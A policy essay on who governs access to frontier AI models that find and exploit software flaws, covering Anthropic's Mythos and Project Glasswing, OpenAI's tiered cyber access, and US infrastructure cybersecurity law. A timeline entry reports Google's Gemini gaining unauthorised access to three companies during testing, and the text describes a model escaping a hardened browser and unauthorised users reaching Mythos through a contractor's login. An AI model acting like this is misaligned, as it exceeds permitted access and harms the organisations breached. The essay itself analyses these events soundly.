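# Who Leads on AI Cybersecurity: AI Companies, Government and the Terms of Access

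## How government and industry shared cybersecurity, and what new AI models changed

Leadership on AI cybersecurity means deciding who may use the AI models that are best at finding and exploiting software flaws, on what conditions, and who repairs the flaws they find. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its developer is the company that builds it and controls who can use it. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic introduced Mythos, a frontier model that it said could identify software vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them on its own, according to *CIA, Industry Officials Warn Advanced AI Models Reshaping Federal Cybersecurity* (Jamison, 2026). Anthropic first offered Mythos to chosen organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. This is an example of staged access, in which a developer releases a model first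 to selected users, and more widely later or never. Staged access comes with terms of access, which set who may use the model, for what, with which safeguards and under what monitoring.

Since April, the developer has usually decided who gets access. Some people support this, others want developers and government to decide together under voluntary rules, and a third group wants public authorities to decide under binding law. The developer's role disrupts an older American division of labour, in which federal agencies coordinate the defence of systems that private companies own. Officials call that division a partnership, but it has always involved more compulsion than the word suggests, and by 2026 parts of it had stopped working.

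### Private owners, public coordinators

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, banking and hospitals whose failure would seriously harm the country. In the United States, private companies run most of it. Dan Richard, an associate deputy director in the CIA's Digital Innovation Directorate, told a conference in May 2026 that private organisations operate 80 per cent, according to Jamison. Other speakers say 85 per cent, a figure that goes back at least to July 2002, when the Bush administration wrote in its National Strategy for Homeland Security that the private sector owned that share of the country's infrastructure. The 9/11 Commission repeated the figure in 2004.

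The 2002 strategy gave no calculation for its figure, and the result would depend on whether one counted sites, market value, customers or capacity. Ownership also varies widely by sector. Most Americans with piped water get it from a publicly owned utility, while investor-owned companies serve most electricity customers. It is safe to say that most critical infrastructure is privately owned, but the figure of 80 or 85 per cent is a convention. It has been influential because it supports the argument that a government that does not own the systems cannot defend them by giving orders to its own staff and has to work through the owners.

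President Clinton drew that conclusion in May 1998, in Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63). A commission he had appointed had warned him the previous autumn that power grids, banks and telephone networks had come to depend on computers and on one another. Clinton set a goal of being able to protect them from deliberate attack within five years. He gave each sector a lead agency (the Treasury for banking and finance, the Energy Department for electric power, oil and gas, the Environmental Protection Agency for water) and told each agency to appoint a liaison to work out a protection plan with an industry counterpart. He preferred market incentives and reserved regulation for material market failures.

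Clinton also encouraged companies to set up what became the sector-based Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. Banks opened theirs in 1999 and other industries followed. A bank might notice, for example, that a burst of fraudulent emails comes from one server and carries the same malicious file. It sends the server's address and the file's digital fingerprint to the centre, where analysts check the report, remove the bank's name if asked, and pass the details to the other members. They can then block the server before the attackers target them. Members benefit only if somebody reports first, and the first to report takes a risk by admitting to regulators, customers and competitors that attackers reached it. Much of the later law on information sharing deals with that risk.

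Later presidents kept Clinton's structure but changed the list of sectors. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 21 set the number at 16 in 2013, and the Biden administration kept that list in 2024, as National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) notes. The day he signed the directive, Obama also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to write a cybersecurity framework with industry. NIST published it in February 2014. The framework sorts security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each function, a company describes its current practice and its goal, then plans how to close the gap. NIST added a sixth function, govern, in 2024. President Trump made the framework compulsory for federal agencies in 2017, but private companies use it by choice or because an insurer,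 a customer or a regulator in their sector asks for it.

In November 2018, Congress turned a directorate of the Department of Homeland Security into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA defends federal civilian networks, warns and advises the owners of critical infrastructure, and coordinates the federal response to major cyberattacks. It can order a federal civilian agency to fix a flaw by a set date, but it can only offer a private utility alerts, scans or a team of specialists, which the utility may decline. In 2021, Congress gave CISA a narrow power to subpoena internet providers to learn who owns an exposed device, so that it can warn the owner.

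Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed CISA to speed up the defence of federal systems, and within days CISA set patching deadlines as short as three days for the most dangerous flaws, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). CISA's general 2021 directive had allowed two weeks for newly catalogued flaws. Neither deadline applied to a private hospital running the same software.

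### Where companies had no choice

The electricity industry has had mandatory cybersecurity rules for most of the partnership's life. After the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission authority to approve and enforce reliability standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a non-profit body in which the industry has a large say, drafts them. The commission can approve a draft, send it back, or order the corporation to address a subject it has neglected. The commission approved the first mandatory cybersecurity standards in January 2008.

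Under these standards, a company that runs large generators or high-voltage lines must list the computer systems the grid depends on, restrict access to them, train staff, report incidents and plan for recovery. At least every 35 days it must check whether its suppliers have issued security patches, and within another 35 days it must install them or write a plan for containing the risk. The corporation can fine companies that violate the standards, and in 2019 it fined one utility group $10 million for 127 violations. The standards don't cover most of the local wires that run to homes.

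A proposal for AI models might copy this arrangement, in which people from the industry write the technical text, because they understand the equipment, and a public authority makes it binding. The process is also slow. The standards came more than four years after the blackout, and 35 days was a reasonable interval at a time when a skilled person needed weeks to work out how to exploit a flaw.

Regulation came faster for pipelines. Until 2021 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airports, had only voluntary guidelines for cyber defence. On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries close to half of the East Coast's fuel, discovered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) in its business network. The company shut the line for several days, and filling stations ran out of fuel. By the end of May the TSA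 had used emergency powers, which let it skip the usual public comment, to order operators to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours and appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour. In July it ordered specific technical measures. Operators objected that some of these did not suit the equipment that runs pumps and valves, and in 2022 the TSA rewrote the directive to focus on outcomes and give companies more say in how to achieve them.

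So the government could replace a voluntary system with binding rules within weeks, once a company had failed publicly and an agency already had the legal power to act. It then spent a year fixing the rules it had written in a hurry.

Congress tried to generalise one of these duties in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The act required CISA to write a rule under which infrastructure companies would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These reports are meant to let CISA warn other potential targets and find patterns in attacks it would otherwise not know about.

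Four years on, the rule is not in force. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and estimated that it would require about 316,000 entities to report, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies complained about its breadth, cost and overlap with other reporting duties. The agency missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of September 2026. It sent a final text to the White House for regulatory review on 1 October 2026, and the text was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect early in 2027, though nobody outside government has seen which companies the final version covers. For now, federal civilian agencies have to report, some sectors, such as pipeline operators, have their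 own reporting duties, and CISA asks everyone else to report voluntarily. The European Union's NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, already requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72.

### The machinery wears out

Companies and agencies need a place to talk as well as written rules. For almost twenty years they had the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). According to CyberScoop, it allowed the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies to meet the owners of water, power, internet and telephone systems and coordinate on attacks and weaknesses.

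CIPAC was valuable because its discussions were private. A 1972 federal law requires agencies that take group advice from outsiders to hold open meetings and publish the papers. A utility won't describe an unrepaired weakness in its control room at an open meeting. Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt an advisory body from the open-meetings law, and the department has done so more than once. It exempted the AI board it set up under President Biden because of the sensitivity of the subject, according to a Federal Register notice.

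The Trump administration abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) within weeks of taking office in 2025, and nothing replaced it for more than a year. On 1 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published the charter of a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Smart Cities Dive describes it as an umbrella for councils of infrastructure operators, government officials and security organisations. HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure* reports that the charter allows councils by sector, across sectors, by industry and by region, and that the framework runs for two years unless the Secretary of Homeland Security extends it under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act. AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory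 Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure* reports that the discussions will be private.

The framework's main achievement so far is to restore a forum that the same administration closed. A commentary in CyberScoop says the seven-page notice could fundamentally change how the government works with private companies, which seems a lot to expect, though the forum's wider membership may turn out to matter. The closure was badly timed, because when Mythos appeared in April 2026, agencies and infrastructure owners had no general forum like the old one in which to discuss it.

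Some owners have meanwhile built their own forum, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response* reports that it began with nine companies, including Berkshire Hathaway Energy and Southern Company, has grown to nearly 50 in six sectors, and is giving new attention to AI. Its members can compare weaknesses and prepare for emergencies, but they cannot supply the knowledge of attackers and their methods that intelligence agencies brought to CIPAC.

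The legal protection for sharing has also weakened. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (here the 2015 information-sharing law, because an agency has the same initials) to reduce the risk of being the first to report a threat. The law left sharing voluntary. If a company passed signs of a cyber threat to the government or another company, the law protected it from antitrust claims and from lawsuits over the sharing, and exempted the information from public disclosure requests. Congress wrote the law to last ten years and let it expire on 30 September 2025.

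The protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that takes the dates from CISA's guidance. Each time, Congress revived the law by attaching it to a temporary funding bill. The latest such bill, which Trump signed on 2 September 2026, funds the government until 11 December, according to Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026), and the law expires the same day. Companies may still share information during a lapse, but the protections do not cover what they share in that time.

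Almost nobody in Congress opposes the law itself, but one committee chairman, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, has been the obstacle to a long renewal. Paul told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he wants any long renewal to include an amendment that would stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend the law to 2035 and says Paul will not let a long extension come forward.

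The House instead put a ten-year renewal into section 1706 of its annual defence bill, which it passed on 22 July. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), the section would also add definitions of AI and of critical infrastructure, and require the government to keep the ability to share threat data in real time. The Senate's defence bill has been stuck since 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 over matters unrelated to cybersecurity.

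In the first days of December 2026, the law had little more than a week left to run. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported that congressional leaders were negotiating another temporary funding bill, of roughly three months. A dispute over money for the war with Iran was holding it up. Leaders were also considering combining it with the defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. A combined bill could enact the ten-year renewal if negotiators keep section 1706. A funding bill alone might extend the law by another three months. If neither passes, the law will lapse for a third time. Paul will lose control of the committee in January in any case, when Democrats take over the chairs. They won a Senate majority of 56 to 44 in November, as Lau,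 Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

The lapses seem to have done more to stop the network from growing than to disrupt existing sharing. Thirty-five business associations told Congress in a letter of 1 November that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty, but they are lobbying for the renewal and would be expected to stress the danger. Michael Daniel also has reason to want the law, because he leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members share threat data. Yet he told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the doubt had possibly kept new organisations from starting to share.

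Freezing the law matters more now than it would have in 2020, because its definitions are older than generative AI. Daniel would like Congress to add new kinds of threat, such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in a 20 November report that worry about liability is a main reason companies hesitate to share what they know about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times. A senior White House official said in July that Gold Eagle, the new federal clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds, depends on the law and would be "fundamentally challenged" without it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

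### How people find and repair a flaw

All of these arrangements serve the repair of faulty software, which is the process the new models affect. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner never meant to allow. For example, a programmer might set aside memory for a name of 100 characters and forget to check the input's length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can make the machine run the attacker's own instructions. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the mistake to gain access. Many vulnerabilities never have an exploit, because they are hard to reach or because nobody has tried to write one.

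Security researchers and software makers follow a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to whoever maintains the software. The maintainer reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, writes a patch and tests that it breaks nothing else. The flaw gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The maintainer publishes the patch and a description together, and users then have to install the patch.

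Keeping a flaw secret protects users while no patch exists, but a maintainer with no deadline may never act on the report, so researchers set one. Project Zero, a research team at Google, ordinarily gives a maintainer 90 days before it publishes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which steps in when a flaw affects many products at once, allows 45 days. Such flaws are the hardest to handle. One faulty component may be in hundreds of products, and every maker needs to know about the flaw before the public does, but each additional person who knows could leak it.

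The government supports this routine without running it. CISA pays a non-profit contractor, MITRE, to operate the public catalogue, and itself keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. The catalogue has proved fragile. In April 2025 MITRE's contract came within a day of running out before CISA extended it. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a plan in Congress to write the agency's role in the programme into law. NIST used to add an analysis of severity and affected products to each entry but now does so only for some, which Daniel attributes to fewer staff and less money.

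When a patch is published, attackers compare the old code with the new to find the flaw it fixes. Anyone who has not yet installed the patch is then more exposed than before. Hospitals and factories often take months to install patches because they cannot switch off a scanner or a production line at will, and some old equipment will never get a patch.

The routine rests on the unstated assumption that finding a serious flaw and building an exploit for it takes scarce human skill. That scarcity kept the number of reports manageable for maintainers, and it usually gave defenders days or weeks to install a patch before attackers could exploit the flaw. A model that does both jobs by itself removes the scarcity, and someone can run a thousand copies of it at once. Each copy can read a large body of code, run the program to test possible flaws, and write exploits to confirm which are real.

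In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated Mythos Preview, the version that Anthropic gave its first users. The model solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. A year earlier, no model could solve exercises at that level. The institute also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, which it estimated would take a human specialist about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is stronger evidence about weakly defended networks, which include many that run critical infrastructure, than about well-guarded ones such as a bank's.

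These abilities help both attackers and defenders, and which side gains more depends on timing. The simplest argument for staged access is that defenders who get such a model first can search their own code, repair what they find and publish patches before attackers have anything comparable. But the model speeds up only part of the work. It can produce a thousand reports overnight, but maintainers still have to check them, and many maintainers of open-source software are unpaid volunteers. Operators then have to install the patches. Jamison reported that Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the Pentagon, warned at a conference in May that traditional patching timelines may no longer be enough. At the same conference, the head of Qualys urged agencies to automate repairs as well. His company sells patch-management software, but he has identified the right bottleneck. A 35-day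 cycle for reading patch notices looks very long if a working exploit can follow a patch within hours.

### A tool that needs permission

American agencies have always relied on private firms for security products. A firm that sells antivirus software or a network scanner normally wants as many customers as it can get, and an agency with the budget can buy the product and keep running it on its own machines. A frontier model under staged access, by contrast, stays on computers that the developer controls or supervises. The developer can log and filter the user's requests, refuse some kinds altogether, or close the account. The U.S. government therefore needs a company's permission, and must accept its terms, to use one of the best defensive tools in existence.

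The change is clear in how newly discovered software flaws are disclosed. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and defends national security systems, finds such flaws and sometimes prefers to keep them for spying. Since the Obama years, an interagency panel has weighed each such case and decided whether and when to tell the software's maker. The White House published the panel's rules in 2017. No such panel oversees an AI developer whose model finds serious flaws in widely used software. The developer decides whom to tell first, subject to the customs of coordinated disclosure and its own promises.

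The government can also restrict AI companies' models, up to a point. In June 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to take Mythos and a second model, Claude Fable 5, offline over security worries, then relaxed the order some weeks later, according to The Record. By July, within about a month of the order, a White House official was saying that the new clearinghouse would use Mythos to look for flaws.

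Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers, who work on infrastructure security at Auburn University, write in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission* (2026) that it matters less whether responsibility sits with an AI czar, a new force or the existing agencies than that somebody has clear objectives, authority and accountability. They are right that a title settles little, but it still matters who is responsible, because the work divides into jobs that require different knowledge and powers. Four of these jobs make up leadership as we use the term here.

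1. Choosing who gets access. Somebody decides which organisations may use a model, and in what order. A large bank and a rural water utility may both have a claim, and the utility has far fewer people who could make use of it. The old partnership had no close equivalent, apart from deciding who may see classified warnings.
2. Setting the terms. Somebody decides what users may do with the model, which safeguards stay switched on, what records the developer keeps and what happens to a user who breaks the rules. Terms decide a good deal that the choice of users leaves open, because a user whom the model refuses to help with exploits has a different tool from one whom it helps.
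3. Testing models before release. Somebody measures what a model can do, and how well its safeguards resist people who try to get round them, early enough for the answer to affect the decision. In the United States the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, does this by agreement with developers.
4. Coordinating the repair of flaws. Somebody receives what the models find, weeds out duplicates and false alarms, tells the right maintainers, and sees to it that patches reach the operators who need them most.

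The four jobs can be divided among different bodies. A developer could choose the users while a federal agency coordinates repairs, and a testing body could have the power to block a release or only the right to examine the model. An organization that is good at one job may not be good at another. The developer knows its model better than anyone else but has no authority over a utility that will not patch its systems. CISA knows the utilities, but it has never had to decide who may buy a product. Much of the disagreement between the three positions is about which of these jobs matters most and who can be trusted with it.

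The main events of 2026 up to early December, with the expiry still to come, ran as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January – 3 February | The 2015 information-sharing law lapses for the second time | Bureaucracy Times |
| April | Anthropic introduces Mythos through Project Glasswing | Jamison |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security | Bureaucracy Times |
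| June | The administration forces Anthropic to take Mythos and Claude Fable 5 offline, then relaxes the order weeks later | The Record |
| 1 July | Homeland Security publishes the charter of ANCHOR-CI, the successor to CIPAC | CyberScoop |
| July | The White House unveils Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws | The Record |
| 22 July | The House passes a defence bill that would renew the 2015 law to 2035 | Bureaucracy Times |
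| 2 September | Trump signs the temporary funding bill that runs to 11 December | Legal 500 |
| September | Google discloses that its Gemini model gained unauthorised access to three companies during testing | Cilluffo and Sellers |
| 1 October | CISA sends the final incident-reporting rule to the White House for review | MeriTalk |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterm elections | Lau and colleagues |
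| 20 November | The Government Accountability Office reports on AI and cybersecurity | Bureaucracy Times |
| 11 December | The 2015 law expires unless Congress extends it again | MeriTalk |

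## The case for letting developers decide who gets access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview from general release and offer it to organisations it had chosen. No law required it to do either. The executive order that gave the federal government a formal role in such releases came eight weeks later.

Supporters of this arrangement make four arguments, some stronger than others. They say that a developer knows its model before anyone else does, can watch how people use it and cut off their access, bears the liability if things go wrong, and can act before any agency has a process.

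A developer sees the evidence first. In its own testing, Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Experts working with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, had it break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer underneath, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI then rated the model Critical on its own cyber risk scale. Without results like these, an official deciding on access would be guessing.

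The developer also controls access directly and has options short of closing an account. In its April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI says it can cut a user's quota, require new proof of identity or move the user to a lower tier.

The claim about liability is the weakest. OpenAI writes in the plan that private companies have an "important responsibility," but it offers no compensation to a hospital attacked by an approved user, and American law has yet to settle how far a developer is liable for what its customers do with a model. Fear of lawsuits also gives a developer a reason to approve fewer users, whether or not that makes the country safer. It may be liable for harm done by a user it approved, but it is much less likely to be liable for an attack on a water utility that it denied access.

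Speed is a better argument. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, every week officials spend designing a selection process shortens defenders' head start. The newsletter writer thezvi wrote of the limited release in April, in *Claude Mythos #2*, that "all alternatives were vastly worse." He argued that senior officials had kept insisting such a model would never arrive, and so had left industry to deal with it.

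Developers' knowledge and control are good reasons for them to administer access, but don't establish that they should decide who gets it. A telephone company carries out a wiretap because it has the equipment, but a judge decides whose line it may tap. Anthropic could likewise give its test results to an agency and open or close accounts as the agency directed, but in April 2026 no agency was ready to do this. The case for letting developers decide therefore depends heavily on speed, and it weakens as the government builds its own process.

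### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to its *Project Glasswing* page. Anthropic later counted about 50 partners in this first phase.

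Partners could use the model through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic pledged $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in usage credits for partners. Beyond the credits, partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In return, partners were to use the model for defensive work and pool what they learned, and Anthropic promised a public progress report after 90 days.

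Most of the work is searching the partner's own code. Anthropic and its partners built software that directs the model to map a codebase, start several copies of itself to scan different parts, sort the findings and write reports. Engineers then check the reports and write patches, often with the model's help.

The choice of partners suited Anthropic's business. Three of them sell access to its models through their clouds, and all are customers it would want to keep once the credits ran out. Three weeks after the launch, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reported that the company was considering investment offers at a valuation above $900 billion, and that its pitch to investors included paying for the computers to run Mythos more widely. Bruce Schneier, a veteran security expert, called the launch "very much a PR play", though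 he added that those panicking about its implications were right.

A more innocent explanation fits the list equally well, which is that these companies write or run the operating systems, browsers and cloud services that everybody else depends on. One repair by Microsoft or the Linux developers protects millions of users outside Glasswing. An outsider would need to know which organisations Anthropic turned down, and why, to tell the two explanations apart.

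Anthropic failed almost at once to keep unauthorized users out of its Mythos model. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day it was announced. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor, and did not use the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond one vendor's environment, The Next Web reported.

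The reply does not explain the two weeks. The group gave Bloomberg a live demonstration, so Anthropic had not yet cut off its access when reporters inquired. Little harm seems to have followed, since the forum's members collect information about unreleased models as a hobby. The episode is better evidence against Anthropic's monitoring than against its choice of partners, because a contractor's login would have let the group in just as easily if the government had approved the list of partners.

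### What the partners found and who fixed it

Anthropic gave its first results on 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). It and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in important software. The partners' own engineers produced much of that count, and Anthropic did not say how many of the flaws outsiders had checked or how many had patches. According to the update, Cloudflare, which carries and protects a good deal of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with the help of an older Anthropic model.

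Anthropic was more open about a separate project, in which it used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source programs. It published a count for each stage.

| Stage of the open-source scan, up to 22 May | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Findings of any severity | 23,019 |
| Findings that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical findings that experts had assessed, mostly at six outside firms | 1,752 |
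| Assessed findings that were real | 1,587 |
| Assessed findings that were real and also high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the assessed findings were real, which is a good rate for any scanner, but only about six in ten were as serious as the model had estimated. Maintainers had patched 14 per cent of the serious flaws they had been told about. Anthropic said that most were still inside the usual 90-day window, and that some maintainers patch without announcing it. It also conceded that it was adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to report more slowly.

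Most of Anthropic's findings were still not marked as fixed at the end of summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) counted 202 marked as fixed among the 26,153 in Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421, which is still under 2 per cent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, so he knows the subject but also competes for attention in it.

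Most of the gap comes from the time people need to check the findings, since Anthropic had passed on fewer than a tenth of them to maintainers. Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that the company was withholding details and asking the public to trust it, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

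Some secrecy is unavoidable while flaws remain unpatched, but it means that the organisation with the strongest interest in a good result also supplies most of the figures. The latest figure is also the largest. A subset of the early participants reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). The participants counted these themselves, and some of the verified flaws may not have been repaired.

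Still, the head start helped partners that owned their code and employed people to fix it. Mozilla had made its repairs before Trump signed the executive order. The head start helped less with open-source software maintained by volunteers, because the AI developer could choose who searched for flaws but could not make volunteers patch them.

### The June expansion

Anthropic soon wanted more partners, and the government had a say in this even without a formal process. According to The Next Web, an unnamed official told the *Wall Street Journal* at the end of April that the White House opposed a plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120. The official's reasons were that more users meant more chances of misuse, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve them without slowing the model down for the federal agencies that already had it.

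On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it had worked closely for several weeks with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Neither Anthropic nor the White House has publicly explained how a plan for 120 organisations that the White House opposed became a plan for about 200 that it apparently accepted.

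The newcomers filled gaps in the first group by adding more organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors whose code others rely on. Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

That is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, because it sends the tool where one repair does the most good. It also excludes almost every hospital and local utility from becoming partners themselves, so small operators have to depend on their suppliers. Anthropic admitted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities, and nobody can pick that many by hand. It planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program, which security teams apply to, and to offer a general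 release once it had strong enough safeguards.

A week later Anthropic launched the successor model, Mythos 5, through Glasswing "in collaboration with the US government". The June order still took the model offline. After two weeks of daily talks, the Commerce Department cleared it for certain trusted partners, reportedly more than 100 institutions, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026).

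### OpenAI's wider gate

OpenAI started with a procedure for admitting users, whereas Anthropic started with a list of them. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which offered individuals an automated identity check and gave a limited set of organisations models that refuse fewer security requests. On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, it said it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added tiers and offered users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained for security work. The model can, for example, look for weaknesses in a finished program without its source code.

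OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) contains the most direct criticism of Anthropic's approach by a competitor, although it does not name the company. OpenAI called it neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria and more automation. OpenAI could more easily be generous with access at that point because, in The Next Web's assessment, GPT-5.4-Cyber was less capable than Mythos at finding new flaws, so a mistake in vetting would have done less harm.

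In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated the tiers with a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers, among other things, to write a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but will not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, writes a procedure for attacking a live website and tests it by breaking into the local test server.

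Users in the higher tiers must meet extra security requirements. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing, while organisations could instead attest that their own login systems did so. OpenAI also warned that it might limit access for customers who want it to keep no record of their requests, or who reach the model through another company's platform, because it would see less of what they were doing. Anthropic's unauthorised users had come in through an outside environment of this kind.

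At the end of April, OpenAI opened the programme to vetted federal, state and local government bodies. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told CNN that the company did not believe it should be the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools" or of what has the highest priority (Gold, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). She said OpenAI would take some guidance from the White House, and that cyber defence should not be reserved for "the Fortune 50".

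The important word in Baker's statement is "sole". In the action plan it published at the same time, OpenAI invites government to identify the sectors and missions where the models would help most, and to lead a hub for sharing threat information. But OpenAI would still vet users and have the power to downgrade or remove them. Baker was offering officials influence over priorities, which is more than Anthropic offered in its April announcement, but not the power to decide who gets access.

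OpenAI also gains from broad access. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream. According to the White House, Anthropic was short of computing power and could not have served many more users. Each company's principle therefore suited its commercial position. This is a reason for caution about both principles, though it doesn't make either wrong.

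### The terms in autumn

By August OpenAI was organising access through a two-tier programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the outer filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives a smaller group OpenAI's specialised security models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), users must pass identity checks, accept monitoring, keep to approved uses and sign legal attestations. From 1 September, individual account holders also needed a hardware security key.

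The tiers differ more than their names suggest. OpenAI measured how often each model would carry out advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into one attack. The general model completed 1.5 per cent of them with its filters on and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red access, completed 95.0 per cent. The test is OpenAI's own, but the gap is too large for minor flaws in the method to explain. Two organisations can therefore both have OpenAI's cyber access but hold quite different tools.

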